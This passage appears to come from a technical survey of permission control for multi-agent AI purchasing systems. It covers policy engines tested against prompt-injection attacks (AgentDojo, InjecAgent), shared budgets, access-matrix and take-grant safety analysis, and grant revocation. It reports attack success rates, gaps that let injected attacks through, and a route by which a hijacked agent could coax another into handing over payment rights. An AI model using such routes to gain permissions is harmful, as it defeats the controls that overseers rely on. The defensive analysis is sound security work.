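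2. The action lies within the agent's scope, completes no forbidden combination and fits the remaining budgets.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can replay it elsewhere.
4. A person has approved the exact action, if a score for irreversibility, reach and data sensitivity exceeds a threshold.
5. The log is available to record the action.
6. The action fits the purpose declared at the start of the session.

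The sixth check compares the action with lists of permitted resources and action types. If the declared purpose is "orders from supplier A", the check will allow P's order for office chairs.

Muruaga proves that no series of admitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome if three conditions hold. For each prohibited outcome, *X* must contain a pair of actions that the outcome requires. *X* must also stay the same throughout the session, and the engine must decide on requests one at a time. The engine will then find the first action of the pair in the history and refuse the second. If instead S's reading and T's message arrived together and two copies of the engine handled them, each copy would find an empty history and admit its request.

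### Testing with a compromised model

To test the engine separately from the model's resistance to manipulation, Muruaga assumed that an attack on the model had succeeded. He used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks built in. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, his software inserted the attacker's call directly. He did this for 609 combinations of task and attack, with and without the engine.

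| Attack | Success without the engine | Success with the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Forbidden combinations did most of the work against the first kind of attack. The reductions in destruction and manipulation came from the purpose check.

The engine also blocked legitimate work. In a separate run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 949 combinations, the share of user tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the engine refused every action that needed approval. It fell by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave the approval, though real people would be slower and less reliable.

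Progent, an earlier policy engine by Shi and colleagues, also let no attacks through in Muruaga's comparison when it used hand-written policies, and user tasks succeeded about as often. Good rules outside the model therefore seem to matter more than this particular design. Muruaga wrote the rules for each domain himself and corrected faulty ones before the final runs. These results show that a suitable list works, but a company would have to write its own without knowing the attacks in advance.

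### When the list is incomplete

Muruaga used InjecAgent, another public set of attacks, to measure the effect of a gap in the list. None of InjecAgent's 544 data-theft attacks succeeded with his full list, but 39.9% did when one pair was missing. A gap also let four deletions succeed in AgentDojo, because the list did not include reading followed by deleting.

Muruaga's AgentDojo office domain has eight types of action, which make 28 pairs. A person can review those one by one. But eight types also make 336 ordered sequences of three different actions, and longer attacks are possible too. Muruaga suggests starting from the outcomes the company wants to prevent and working back to the actions each requires. His coverage score then measures how many of those outcomes the list addresses, so even a perfect score can miss important outcomes that nobody thought of.

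The list also depends on correct labels. In a third set of attacks, two tools for exporting data were labeled "write" instead of "send externally", and 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded. Muruaga says the existing pair would have stopped them if the tools had been labeled correctly. Labels that are too broad also block legitimate work. If "place an order" counts as messaging a supplier, S can no longer read a quote and then order from it.

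To let such work proceed, Muruaga allows the declared purpose to switch off a pair for a session when the task openly needs both actions. This would work badly for S. Buying parts requires both reading quotes and writing to suppliers, so the company would have to switch off the pair that keeps A's price from B. A better rule here would track the data and forbid messages to B that contain anything from A's quote.

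Forbidding combinations of actions cannot stop an attack that needs only one permitted action. Of the 510 attacks in InjecAgent that cause direct harm, 60.4% still succeeded with the full list of forbidden combinations in place. Muruaga leaves these attacks to checks on the details of each call, such as the recipient and the amount.

### Limits that several agents share

Bounded Agents also has budgets for delegation depth, potential damage, irreversible actions, data sensitivity, crossings between domains, and computing use, which run down as agents act. None is measured in money, so the company would have to add its 10,000-euro limit as a seventh budget.

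The second theorem concerns damage potential, which Muruaga calls the "blast radius". Every resource gets a score between 0 and 1, for example 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.72 for a customer's personal record. If *βᵢ* is the ceiling for agent *i*, *uᵢ* the amount already used and *Rᵢ* the resources in its scope, the agent can reach

*Bᵢ* = {*r* in *Rᵢ* : score(*r*) ≤ *βᵢ* − *uᵢ*}.

Suppose O has a ceiling of 1 and has used 0.2. It has 0.8 left and can still open the customer record. By default, each delegation lowers the ceiling to 70% of its previous value, so S has a ceiling of 0.7. S also inherits the 0.2 that O has used, so it has 0.5 left, which is enough for the team document but not the customer record.

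The theorem states that *Bᵢ* always lies within *Bᵢ*₋₁, so an attacker who takes over S can reach only what O could reach. It assumes that scopes only narrow, that ceilings never rise, that resource scores are the same for everyone, and that each agent's used amount is at least that of the agent above it.

None of this stops S, T and U from overspending together. If the same rule is applied to money, each agent is within O's limit, because each has a ceiling of 4,000 euros and has spent nothing. T's used amount must include what O has spent but need not include what S has spent. All three can therefore spend their full 4,000, for a total of 12,000, and the theorem still holds for each chain. Muruaga requires the engine to update budgets in one indivisible step before each action, so a version with a single counter for the whole session could stop the spending at 10,000. But his theorem doesn't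 require a shared counter, and the test categories he lists for 99 delegation chains don't include agents that spend in parallel.

A shared counter can also fail if the engine updates it too late. Suppose S, T and U each submit an order for 4,000 euros at 11:00. If the engine adds an order to the total only after the supplier confirms it, it reads a total of zero for each order and admits all three.

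The remedy is to reserve the money before the order goes out, as the Authority Protocol does with its monthly allowance. For each grant *j*, the engine stores the limit *mⱼ*, the confirmed spending *Cⱼ* and the money on hold *Hⱼ*, counting orders by every agent below that grant. It admits an order for amount *a* only if

*Cⱼ* + *Hⱼ* + *a* ≤ *mⱼ* for every grant *j* in the agent's chain.

In the same indivisible step, the engine adds *a* to every *Hⱼ*. S's order then puts 4,000 euros of O's budget on hold, and T's order raises the hold to 8,000. U's order would raise it to 12,000, so the engine refuses that order, though U may still place one for 2,000. The rule also applies further down. If S has spent 2,500 of its 4,000 euros, P cannot place an order for 2,000, even if P's own limit is 3,000.

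The engine records the held money as spent when the supplier confirms the order, and releases it if the supplier rejects the order. If the supplier doesn't answer, the engine has to keep the hold, because the order may have gone through. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent that retries may repeat an action that already succeeded. Each order therefore needs its own number, so that a retry uses the same hold and the supplier can recognise the duplicate. If an agent crashes after reserving money, the engine can safely release the hold once the permission to place the order has expired and the supplier confirms that it never accepted the order.

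Reservations require the engine to be online for every order. O's issuing software can instead divide the budget when it makes the grants, giving 4,000 euros each to S and T and 2,000 to U. Orders then don't need a shared counter, provided each agent's own spending is tracked. But if T needs only 500 euros, its other 3,500 go unused even if U runs short. Smaller portions with refills on request would leave less money unused but require more calls to the engine. Supplier A also cannot confirm that the portions stay within the total budget, because it sees only S's chain, not the grants to T and U.

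*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes systems of independently run agents in which no single party controls the work or sees all of it. Such a system has no obvious place to keep a shared counter or the history needed to check for forbidden combinations. Dividing the budget in advance is therefore safer, even though some of the money will go unspent.

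## Predicting how far a permission can spread

A policy engine checks one action at a time. Before the company deploys its purchasing agents, it may also want to know whether any series of grants allowed by the rules could give S permission to pay. Attenuation doesn't rule this out, because O has permission to pay and attenuation doesn't limit which agents can receive that permission.

### The access matrix and the safety question

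Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave this question an exact form. Their model records all permissions in a table, the access matrix. It has a row for every subject (a person or program that can act) and a column for every object, and subjects count as objects too. Part of the purchasing company's matrix might look like this:

| | Order form | Payment account |
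|---|---|---|
| O | order, delegate | pay |
| S | order | |
| P | | |

Each row lists one agent's capabilities, and each column is the access list for one resource. Only commands can change the matrix. A command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. The six possible operations are entering a right, deleting a right, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. For instance, a command could test whether *x* has both "order" and "delegate" for the order form, then enter "order" in *y*'s cell for that form. Commands cannot contain loops or test for the absence of a right.

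The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, could add a given right to a cell that did not contain it. A right that appears only briefly still counts, which is sensible because an agent that holds the "pay" right for one second can make a payment. Harrison and colleagues recommend first removing from the matrix the subjects trusted not to give the right away. If the finance service stayed in the matrix, the answer for "pay" would always be yes, because it can grant that right to anyone.

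### Why no method answers every case

The proof uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

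Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine:

| Turing machine | Access matrix |
|---|---|
| Cell number *i* | Subject *sᵢ* |
| Cell *i* + 1 comes after cell *i* | *sᵢ* has the right "own" over *sᵢ*₊₁ |
| Cell *i* contains the symbol X | *sᵢ* has the right "X" over itself |
| The head is at cell *j*, in state *q* | *sⱼ* has the right "*q*" over itself |
| Cell *k* is the last one used so far | *sₖ* has the right "end" over itself |

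Each of the machine's rules becomes one or two commands. Suppose the machine, on reading X in state *q*, should write Y, move left and enter state *q*′. The command tests whether some subject *s* owns a subject *s*′ that has "*q*" and "X" over itself. It deletes those two rights, gives *s*′ the right "Y" over itself, and gives *s* the right "*q*′" over itself. If the head moves right beyond the last cell, a different command creates a subject to serve as the next cell.

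At most one command can apply at any time, so the matrix simulates the machine step by step. The right that represents the final state therefore appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that answered every safety question would also decide which Turing machines reach their final states, and no algorithm can do that.

The result also holds for a single, fixed set of commands, because one set can simulate a universal machine that runs any program. A company therefore can't avoid this limit just by never changing its rules. But Harrison and colleagues stress that people can still prove particular systems safe.

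Their proof relies on commands that create subjects, and an orchestrator creates a subject whenever it starts an agent. A fixed maximum number of agents makes the question decidable, but not easy. Without commands that create anything, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the matrix grows. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question remains undecidable even when the system is monotonic, meaning that it never withdraws permissions or removes anything else.

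When every command performs just one operation, Harrison and colleagues could determine whether a permission can leak. Such a command cannot both create an agent and give it a permission, so new agents start out identical and a leak never needs many of them. They admitted that this case is too restricted for interesting systems, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

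Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected the proof for this case, which wrongly assumed that deletions never matter. Deletions can matter because the 1976 definition of a leak compares a cell with its contents immediately beforehand, so taking "pay" away from O and giving it back counts as a leak. The paper also proposed comparing the cell with the starting matrix instead. With that definition, the general question is still undecidable, even for one named agent and one named resource.

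### The take-grant model

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, studied a model with fixed rules instead of arbitrary commands. It represents permissions as a graph. Nodes are subjects or objects, and an arrow from one node to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Two of these rights, "take" and "grant", control how the others spread. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, lists four rules:

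- **Take:** if *x* has "take" over *y*, it can acquire any right that *y* has over a third node.
- **Grant:** if *x* has "grant" over *y*, it can give *y* any right that *x* has over a third node.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new node and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights it has.

In an agent system, P has "take" over S if it can read a log in which S leaves usable tokens.

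Suppose O can pay from the company's account, and the company wants S never to pay. The company therefore gives O no way to grant S anything, but it lets S grant permissions to O so that O can read the files S creates. The graph starts with three nodes, S, O and the account, and S adds a fourth, a shared credential store W.

| Step | Rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create | S creates W and gives itself "take" and "grant" over it |
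| 2 | Grant | S gives O the right "grant" over W |
| 3 | Grant | O puts its permission to pay in W |
| 4 | Take | S takes permission to pay from W |

After the third step, the graph looks like this:

```
S --- grant ---> O --- pay ---> account
|                |                ^
| take, grant    | grant          |
+-----> W <------+                |
        |                         |
        +---------- pay ----------+
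```

The company allowed permissions to pass only from S to O, yet permission to pay has passed from O to S, even though every step followed the rules. O had to cooperate in step 3, but a language model might cooperate if S asked it in the report to store its credentials in W "so that the order can go through".

This reversal is why the safety question is easy here. If all the nodes are subjects, a right can cross any "take" or "grant" arrow in either direction, sometimes with the help of a new node. The rules can't connect groups of nodes that no chain of these arrows already connects, because a new node is attached only to its creator. An agent can therefore acquire a right exactly when a chain of "take" and "grant" arrows, pointing in any direction, connects it to a node that already has the right. A program can check this by visiting each node and arrow once, so its running time grows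 in proportion to the size of the graph.

Objects such as files complicate the condition because they cannot grant or create anything, and rights can pass through them only along certain patterns of arrows. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) showed in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that the general case can still be decided in linear time.

The basic test assumes that everyone cooperates. Snyder also defines theft, in which someone gains a right that none of its original holders grants to anyone. S cannot steal permission to pay in this example because it would need "take" over O, and nobody has that right or can create it for an existing node. The company's protection therefore depends entirely on O refusing to perform step 3. Snyder also gives a method for finding the fewest participants a transfer needs, which here is two.

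Take-grant is a crude description of an agent system. An agent with "grant" over another can pass on everything it has, so the model cannot express "orders but not payments", a limit of 4,000 euros or a maximum delegation depth. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests "meta-permissions" that govern which permissions a delegator may grant, because an agent may be able to do a job but not to judge whether to trust another agent with it. A meta-permission could prevent step 3, but the four rules cannot represent one. The analysis also covers only who can hold a permission, and even if S can never hold permission to pay, it might still persuade O to make a payment.

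### When some principals may change their rules

A company controls some of its rules but not others. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005), in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, studied this situation for trust management, in which access depends on statements from many principals. In their notation, "finance.order" is a role, the set of principals that the finance service allows to place orders. Four types of statement can define it:

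- finance.order ← O: O may order.
- finance.order ← O.order: everyone whom O allows to order may order.
- finance.order ← finance.buyer.order: everyone whom any of the finance service's buyers allows to order may order.
- finance.order ← O.order ∩ register.agent: everyone whom O allows to order may do so, if the company's register also lists them as an agent.

The first statement alone lets O order but not delegate. Together, the first two have the effect of SPKI's delegation bit.

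The analyst then specifies which roles can change. If a role is "growth-restricted", nobody may add statements that define it, and if it is "shrink-restricted", nobody may remove them. In the purchasing example, the company could restrict the roles of the finance service and the register and leave O's unrestricted, because a language model decides what O grants. The analysis covers every set of statements that the permitted changes could produce. Li and colleagues consider six questions:

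| Analysis | Question |
|---|---|
| Simple safety | Could a particular principal ever get access? |
| Simple availability | Will a particular principal always have access? |
| Bounded safety | Will everyone with access always be on a given list? |
| Liveness | Could there be a time when nobody has access? |
| Mutual exclusion | Will no principal ever hold two given permissions at once? |
| Containment | Will everyone with one property always have another? |

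In the paper's example, managers have access to a resource and can share that access, but only with employees. The human resources department decides who is a manager or an employee. Alice is a manager, Bob and Carl are programmers, and Alice has given Bob access. The analysis shows that an outsider, Eve, could get access, because the department could hire her. Alice will always have access, since nobody may remove the statements that give it to her. People other than Alice and Bob can get access, but only employees can ever have it.

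Li and colleagues regard that last result, a case of containment, as the most natural kind of requirement, because a company can't list everybody it should keep out or everybody it will hire. It also can't name in advance agents that exist for a few minutes, but it can ask whether every agent that could place an order will be in its register. The answer is no with only the second statement above, because O could add anyone, and yes with only the fourth.

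The first five analyses take polynomial time, so their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the policy's size. They are fast because adding a statement can only add members to a role. To find who will always have access, the program removes every statement that somebody could remove. To find who could get access, it assumes that every unrestricted role includes everyone.

Containment is harder because a new statement can make the answer change in either direction. The difficulty depends on which types of statement the language allows:

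| Statements allowed | Complexity of containment |
|---|---|
| Named members and whole roles (the first two types) | Polynomial time |
| These plus intersections (the fourth type) | coNP-complete |
| The first two plus linked roles (the third type) | PSPACE-complete |
| All four | Decidable, in coNEXP |

The coNP-complete case is essentially as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. With all four types, the smallest counterexample may be exponentially larger than the policy. These are worst cases, and a small policy may still be easy to check.

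Once the answers are acceptable, the company has to repeat the analysis only when somebody wants to change a restricted role. O can keep issuing grants in the meantime, because the analysis already accounted for anything O might do. The analysis also lets the company enforce rules that the language cannot express. For example, no statement can prevent a principal from belonging to two roles, but the company can reject any change that would make this possible.

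### Choosing a language that software can analyse

The register condition in the purchasing example needs an intersection, so checking containment is no longer guaranteed to be quick. The condition still seems worth keeping, because without it O could give access to anybody. Linked roles would let the finance service trust every present and future buyer with one statement, but the company could name its few orchestrators one by one and keep the analysis simpler.

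Many companies instead use role-based access control, in which administrators assign users to roles that carry permissions. Changes by different administrators can interact in unintended ways, as *Policy analysis for Administrative Role-Based Access Control* notes. It shows that deciding whether a group of administrators could eventually put a user in a role is PSPACE-complete, and gives algorithms for simpler policy languages. *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, by Jha, Li and colleagues, also shows that security analysis of such policies is PSPACE-complete in general. An agent allowed to assign roles to other agents is also an administrator, and it may make many more changes than a person would.

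The company can also simplify the analysis by ignoring amounts, expiry times and depth limits and considering only which agents can grant permissions to which others. As long as the missing details only ever restrict grants, the simplified model allows everything the real system allows and possibly more. So if S can never get permission to pay in the model, it can't in the real system either. If S can get permission in the model, somebody has to check whether one of the omitted limits would prevent it. A few false alarms are acceptable for a permission as dangerous as "pay".

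### Proofs about agent systems

*When Answering Is Administering* (2026) proves limits on which policy changes an agent's software can safely accept from partly trusted parties. Without a record of who wrote each restriction, the software can safely accept only changes that continue to deny everything the policy currently denies. With such a record, it can let each party lift its own restrictions but nobody else's. The paper also identifies three facts about a permission design that predict whether it will preserve the operator's restrictions, and confirms the predictions on ten agent systems. These results are close to the safety question because they concern how a whole series of changes can affect a policy.

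Ibrahim and Li prove two other properties, that their delegation layer preserves the existing policy and that its authorisation of agents is sound. Their check shows whether an agent has access in the current graph. To predict whether S could get access later, the company would also have to analyse the links that agents may add.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes AITH, a delegation protocol by Chen whose five security theorems were checked with Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols. The proofs assume an attacker who controls the network and can intercept, alter or invent messages but cannot break the cryptography. The proofs are useful against forged grants, but in the four-node example O's grant to W is genuine, and S gets permission to pay without forging anything.

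## Which grants fall when one is withdrawn

Suppose S has given P permission to read quotes and place orders, and O withdraws its grant to S while P is halfway through its work. S loses its permissions, but P may or may not lose the ones S gave it. Even if supplier A learns of the withdrawal immediately, it needs a rule for deciding which other grants to stop honouring.

### Recursive revocation in System R

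Griffiths and Wade (1976) worked out such a rule for System R, an IBM research database, in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*. A user who created a table held every permission on it and could grant these to others, with or without the right to grant them further. Users could later revoke only the grants they had made.

After a revocation, permissions had to be the same as if the grant had never occurred. If users made the grants *G*₁ to *Gₙ* in that order and somebody revoked *Gᵢ*, the result had to match the sequence

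*G*₁, …, *Gᵢ*₋₁, *Gᵢ*₊₁, …, *Gₙ*.

Suppose O grants S a permission and S grants it to P. If O withdraws its grant, P loses the permission too, as does anyone who got it from P, because S could not have granted it without O's grant. This is called recursive, or cascading, revocation. P keeps the permission only if it also has it from a source that doesn't depend on O's grant to S.

This definition is also why System R trimmed grants that were too wide instead of rejecting them. Suppose S uses a single command to give P permission to read quotes and place orders, and O then revokes only S's permission to place orders. If the system rejected such grants, the whole command would fail when the history was replayed, and P could no longer read quotes. With trimming, P loses only the permission to place orders.

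Deciding whether a source is independent is harder. Suppose O, the table's creator, grants S a permission at 10:00, S grants it to P at 10:15, and P grants it back to S at 10:30. When O revokes its grant, S still has one from P, and P still has one from S. A program that checked only whether each agent had a grant left would let both keep the permission, even though it no longer comes from O.

System R gives each grant a timestamp to avoid tracing every chain back to the creator. After removing a grant, it finds *m*, the earliest time at which any remaining grant gave the holder the permission and the right to pass it on. It then revokes every grant of that permission that the holder made before *m*. The only remaining grant to S dates from 10:30, so System R revokes S's 10:15 grant to P. P then no longer has the permission, so System R also revokes P's grant to S.

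The cascade also affected things that users had built with their permissions. A user could save a query as a "view", and System R deleted the view if its creator lost all permissions on the underlying table. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent might be a monthly order that S set up with a supplier. Revoking S's permission does not cancel that order unless somebody has recorded that the order depends on the permission.

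### The fault Fagin corrected

The example now includes a second orchestrator, E, which gets its authority from the finance service independently of O. The agents make these grants of the same permission, and O revokes its grant at 11:00.

| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | O to S |
| 10:15 | S to P |
| 10:30 | E to S |
| 10:45 | S to P again |

When O's grant to S is withdrawn, S keeps the permission because E also granted it. S's first grant to P, made at 10:15, falls because S had permission only from O at that time. The second grant, made at 10:45, should survive because S would have had E's permission by then even if O had never granted anything.

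In System R, P would have lost the permission anyway. When an issuer repeated a grant, the system kept the earlier timestamp and ignored the later grant, so it had no record of the 10:45 grant to support P once the 10:15 grant fell. In 1978, Ronald Fagin showed that System R could deny users permissions they should have had. He corrected this by letting the system store several grants from one user to another, and proved the modified mechanism correct. The fault still matters for agents because software that gets no reply often repeats its request, and a system that discards the apparent duplicate may discard the only grant that would survive a later revocation.

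Griffiths and Wade proposed optional labels because an issuer may not want a permission to remain in force through another source. For example, O might give S a permission only so that S can pass it to P, and expect P to lose it when O revokes its grant to S. If O labels its grant and S uses the same label for its grant to P, revoking O's grant ends both, even if E has also given S the permission.

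Niyikiza's tokens behave like labelled grants by default, because a hash ties each one to its parent. If S made P's token from the one O issued, withdrawing O's token also invalidates P's. S would then have to issue P a new token based on E's grant.

### Revocation without a cascade

A cascading revocation can delete many permissions that people still need. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, give the example of somebody who changes jobs and no longer needs their old permissions. Revoking these also deletes every permission that colleagues received through that person, and somebody has to issue them all again. The paper therefore adds a non-cascading revocation, which leaves the colleagues' permissions in place. The company might want this if it moved S from purchasing to invoicing while P was still placing orders.

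With signed chains, P's chain includes O's grant to S, so supplier A should reject the chain once O withdraws that grant, even if the other grants are left in place. To keep P working, O would have to issue a grant directly to P.

*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies revocations along three dimensions. Suppose O revokes S's permission to place orders. S has granted this permission to P, and has also received it from T, another agent that got its authority from O.

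| Dimension | Choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | local | P keeps the permission S gave it |
| | global | P loses it too, unless another grant supports it |
| Dominance | weak | S keeps the permission it has from T |
| | strong | S loses T's grant as well, because T depends on O |
| Resilience | delete | T can grant S the permission again later |
| | negative | O records a ban that overrides later grants until O lifts it |

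Two choices in each dimension make eight kinds of revocation. System R uses a weak global delete. A weak local delete suits the agent that moves to invoicing. If an attacker has taken control of S, the company needs a strong global negative revocation, because otherwise S could keep using T's grant or ask T for a new one. If S has received a faulty update, a strong local negative revocation might be suitable, because the company wants to stop S from acting but has no reason to doubt the grants S made before the update.

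Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, conclude that the right kind of revocation depends on the reason for revoking. If an employee changes jobs, the grants they made can stay, but grants made by someone who abused their rights should be withdrawn. They also argue that weak negative revocations are contradictory, because a weak revocation leaves other issuers' grants alone and a negative one is meant to override them. That would leave six useful kinds of revocation.

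Cramer and Casini also found faults in the original definitions, including a race between two actions. Suppose O has granted a permission directly to both S and P, and S grants P the same permission at about the same time as O performs a strong global delete on S. If O acts first, P is unaffected, but if S acts first, P loses even the permission it got directly from O. Agents working in parallel could easily cause this, and it would be hard to explain to anyone trying to find out why P stopped working.

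Removing the agent that performed a strong delete also doesn't undo the delete. If a hijacked agent with the right to revoke deletes S's permission, S doesn't get it back when the company takes away the agent's right to revoke. Cramer and Casini therefore use negative authorisations, or bans, for strong revocations, so the original grant stays in the records and becomes active again once the ban no longer applies.

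### Bans that conflict

Bans can also fail when an agent has the same permission from two orchestrators. In Hagström and colleagues' definition, O's ban on P blocks a grant from S only if S depends on O, meaning that every chain to S passes through O. Suppose orchestrators O and E have both given S the permission, S grants it to P, and both orchestrators ban P. S depends on neither orchestrator, because it has a grant from each. Neither ban blocks S's grant, so P can place orders even though every chain to P passes through an orchestrator that has banned P.

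Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues call this kind of result a security threat in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*. They show that a safer definition avoids it, but deciding whether a principal has access then becomes NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Limiting delegation chains to a fixed length makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. If every principal has only one place in a tree, the time grows with the square of the system's size. A depth limit of two or three, which companies may already want for other reasons, would also make bans easier to enforce correctly.

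### When several agents grant the same permission

Suppose now that E grants its permission to P instead of S, so P has permission to order from both S and E:

```
finance service ---> O ---> S ---+
       |                         v
       +-----------> E --------> P
```

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a paper published in August, propose a rule for such cases. VERA stands for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, and an edge is a single grant in a graph like this one. Under its rule, an agent keeps a permission as long as at least one valid path leads to it from a trust root. If *G* is the graph and reach(*G*) the set of agents that such a path can reach, revoking grant *e* removes

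*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*).

The backslash means "except", so *T* contains the agents that had the permission before the revocation and have no path to it afterwards. If O withdraws its grant to S, only S loses the permission, because P still has a path through E. A program can compute *T* with two searches of the graph, one with the grant and one without it.

A tree cascade would instead remove S and everything below it, including P. This is correct when each agent has one issuer, but it revokes too much when agents can have several. The Agent Passport System, another proposal for AI agents, gives every agent a single parent and uses a tree cascade.

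A cascade that stops at an organisation's border has the opposite fault. Suppose P belongs to an outside contractor and E has granted it nothing. When O revokes its grant to S, both S and P should lose the permission, but a cascade that covers only the company's own records would take it from S and not from P. Liu and colleagues point out that existing tools usually work within one domain. For example, an OAuth client revokes a token at the server that issued it, and that server has no general way to revoke tokens issued elsewhere.

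Two revocations can also have an effect that neither has alone. In the graph above, withdrawing O's grant to S removes only S, and withdrawing E's grant to P removes nobody. If both happen together, P has no path left:

| Grants withdrawn | Agents that fall |
|---|---|
| O to S | S |
| E to P | none |
| both | S and P |

If two servers each compute the effect of one revocation on the original graph and the company combines the answers, P stays active. In simulations with 200 random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 sets of revocations. The company can avoid this error by removing both grants before searching the graph, or by processing the revocations one at a time and updating the graph after each. Such mistakes are most likely when a company closes a project or responds to an attack, because it then withdraws many grants at once.

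### Proving who fell

Supplier A cannot search the company's graph without a copy of it. In VERA, the company sends the supplier a list of the agents that lost the permission and a valid path for each agent that kept it. A signed roster of all agents that had the permission before the withdrawal lets the supplier check that each one appears in exactly one of the two groups.

The company could still make P look cut off by leaving out E's grant. VERA therefore requires the organisation that runs each fallen agent to produce a signed list of every grant the agent had accepted. The supplier checks that each grant on the list either has been revoked or comes from another fallen agent. The software rejected all 40 forged proofs that left out a surviving grant.

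Checking a proof for a graph of 2,000 agents took a median of 464 milliseconds. That seems acceptable, because the supplier does it when a revocation arrives, not for every order. The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback. The proof is about two thirds the size of the full signed graph, so a supplier still learns a lot about how the company organises its agents.

### What the tests of VERA measured

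Liu and colleagues tested VERA on workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, recording 500 traces. Their software converted calls between agents into 2,000 signed grants. At least one agent had several issuers in 13 of the 25 combinations, and agents from different organisations shared another agent in 8.

They then withdrew grants one at a time. In all 320 cases where an agent lost one grant but still had authority through another path, VERA preserved the agent and a tree cascade removed it. Across 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade removed exactly the right agents 35.7% of the time. A cascade that stopped at the organisation's border was right 49.0% of the time, but in all 880 cases where removals should have crossed the border, it left at least one agent active that should have been removed.

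The 320 cases provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice. By definition, VERA keeps an agent that has another path and a tree cascade removes it, so the result mainly confirms that the software follows its rules. Because the repeated runs were deterministic, the traces contain only 25 different situations, 18 of which come from variations on a single customer-support system.

The signed grants also came from calls that the researchers' software had labelled as delegations. In a real deployment, one agent may call another without giving it any permission, or all the agents may share one login, in which case there is no separate grant to revoke.

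Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 open-source LangGraph applications that other people wrote, and 31 of the graphs contained a step that several other steps led to. They could test only 18 of the graphs, because the other 29 had loops, which VERA's method doesn't handle directly. In those 18, a tree cascade gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of the connections. The graphs show which steps can follow which, not who granted permissions to whom. They make it plausible that agents will often have several issuers, but nobody has yet measured this in production.

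### Partial survival and the right to revoke

P's two grants may also differ. Suppose S lets P spend 3,000 euros and E lets it spend 1,000. When O withdraws its grant to S, P should keep its permission to place orders, but only up to 1,000 euros. The company has to apply the rule to each permission and limit separately, because P's remaining valid path may not cover everything P was allowed to do before.

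The revocation specification for UCAN, a format for delegated permissions, contains a similar example. Erin has permissions X, Y and Z through two chains, one supporting X and Y and the other supporting Y and Z. When somebody revokes a grant in the first chain, Erin loses X but keeps Y and Z.

UCAN also lets any issuer further up a chain revoke a grant below it, whereas System R let users revoke only grants they had made themselves. O could therefore withdraw S's grant to P and leave S's other grants alone. An issuer can delegate the right to revoke to somebody outside the chain, such as a security team. This would be useful if an attacker controlled S, because the company could not rely on S to withdraw anything.

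### When one valid path is not enough

VERA's rule works only when a grant from any one issuer is sufficient, so it is wrong for joint approval. If a large order needs approval from both S and E, P should lose permission to place it as soon as either withdraws. More generally, if an action needs *k* approvals, P keeps the permission only while at least *k* of its issuers still have authority and have not withdrawn their grants. VERA covers the case where *k* is 1, and Liu and colleagues say that other policies need a different formula. The company should also check that the approvals are independent. If S and T are the two approvers and both depend on O, an attacker who controls O may be able to obtain both approvals.

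A stolen key requires a wider revocation. Suppose E has also granted S permission to order, and a thief copies S's key. If the company withdrew only O's grant to S, the thief could still use E's grant. The company therefore has to remove S from the graph, along with every grant to or from S. P can then keep a permission that E granted it directly, unless there are signs that the thief has reached P.

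The company may want to keep grants that S signed before the theft. It can't rely on the dates in them, because the thief can sign a new grant and date it before the theft. It needs a record that somebody else made at the time of signing. System R didn't have this problem, because the database assigned the timestamps.

The timing of grants also matters when an issuer turns out never to have had the right to grant a permission. Suppose that, in the table of grants, S never granted P the permission a second time. At 11:00, the finance service discovers that O had no right to give S anything. System R would remove P's permission, because S had no valid permission to pass on at 10:15. VERA would let P keep it, because the graph still contains a path from E through S to P and the formula ignores the order of the grants.

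VERA's answer is sensible if O withdrew a valid grant because its part of the work was finished. S now has authority from E, and stopping P would achieve nothing. If O was never entitled to make the grant, System R's answer looks better, because S gave P a permission that S did not have. E's later grant to S doesn't show that E also wanted P to have the permission. If P still needs it, S can issue a new grant, and the company then has a record of a decision that S was entitled to make. Whether P's earlier orders remain valid is a legal question.

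Grants on separate paths may still have a common cause. E might have granted P a permission because it read a report in which S recommended P. If an attacker used S to write that report, removing S from the graph leaves E's grant intact, and searching the graph won't reveal the connection. An investigator would need a record of what E had read.

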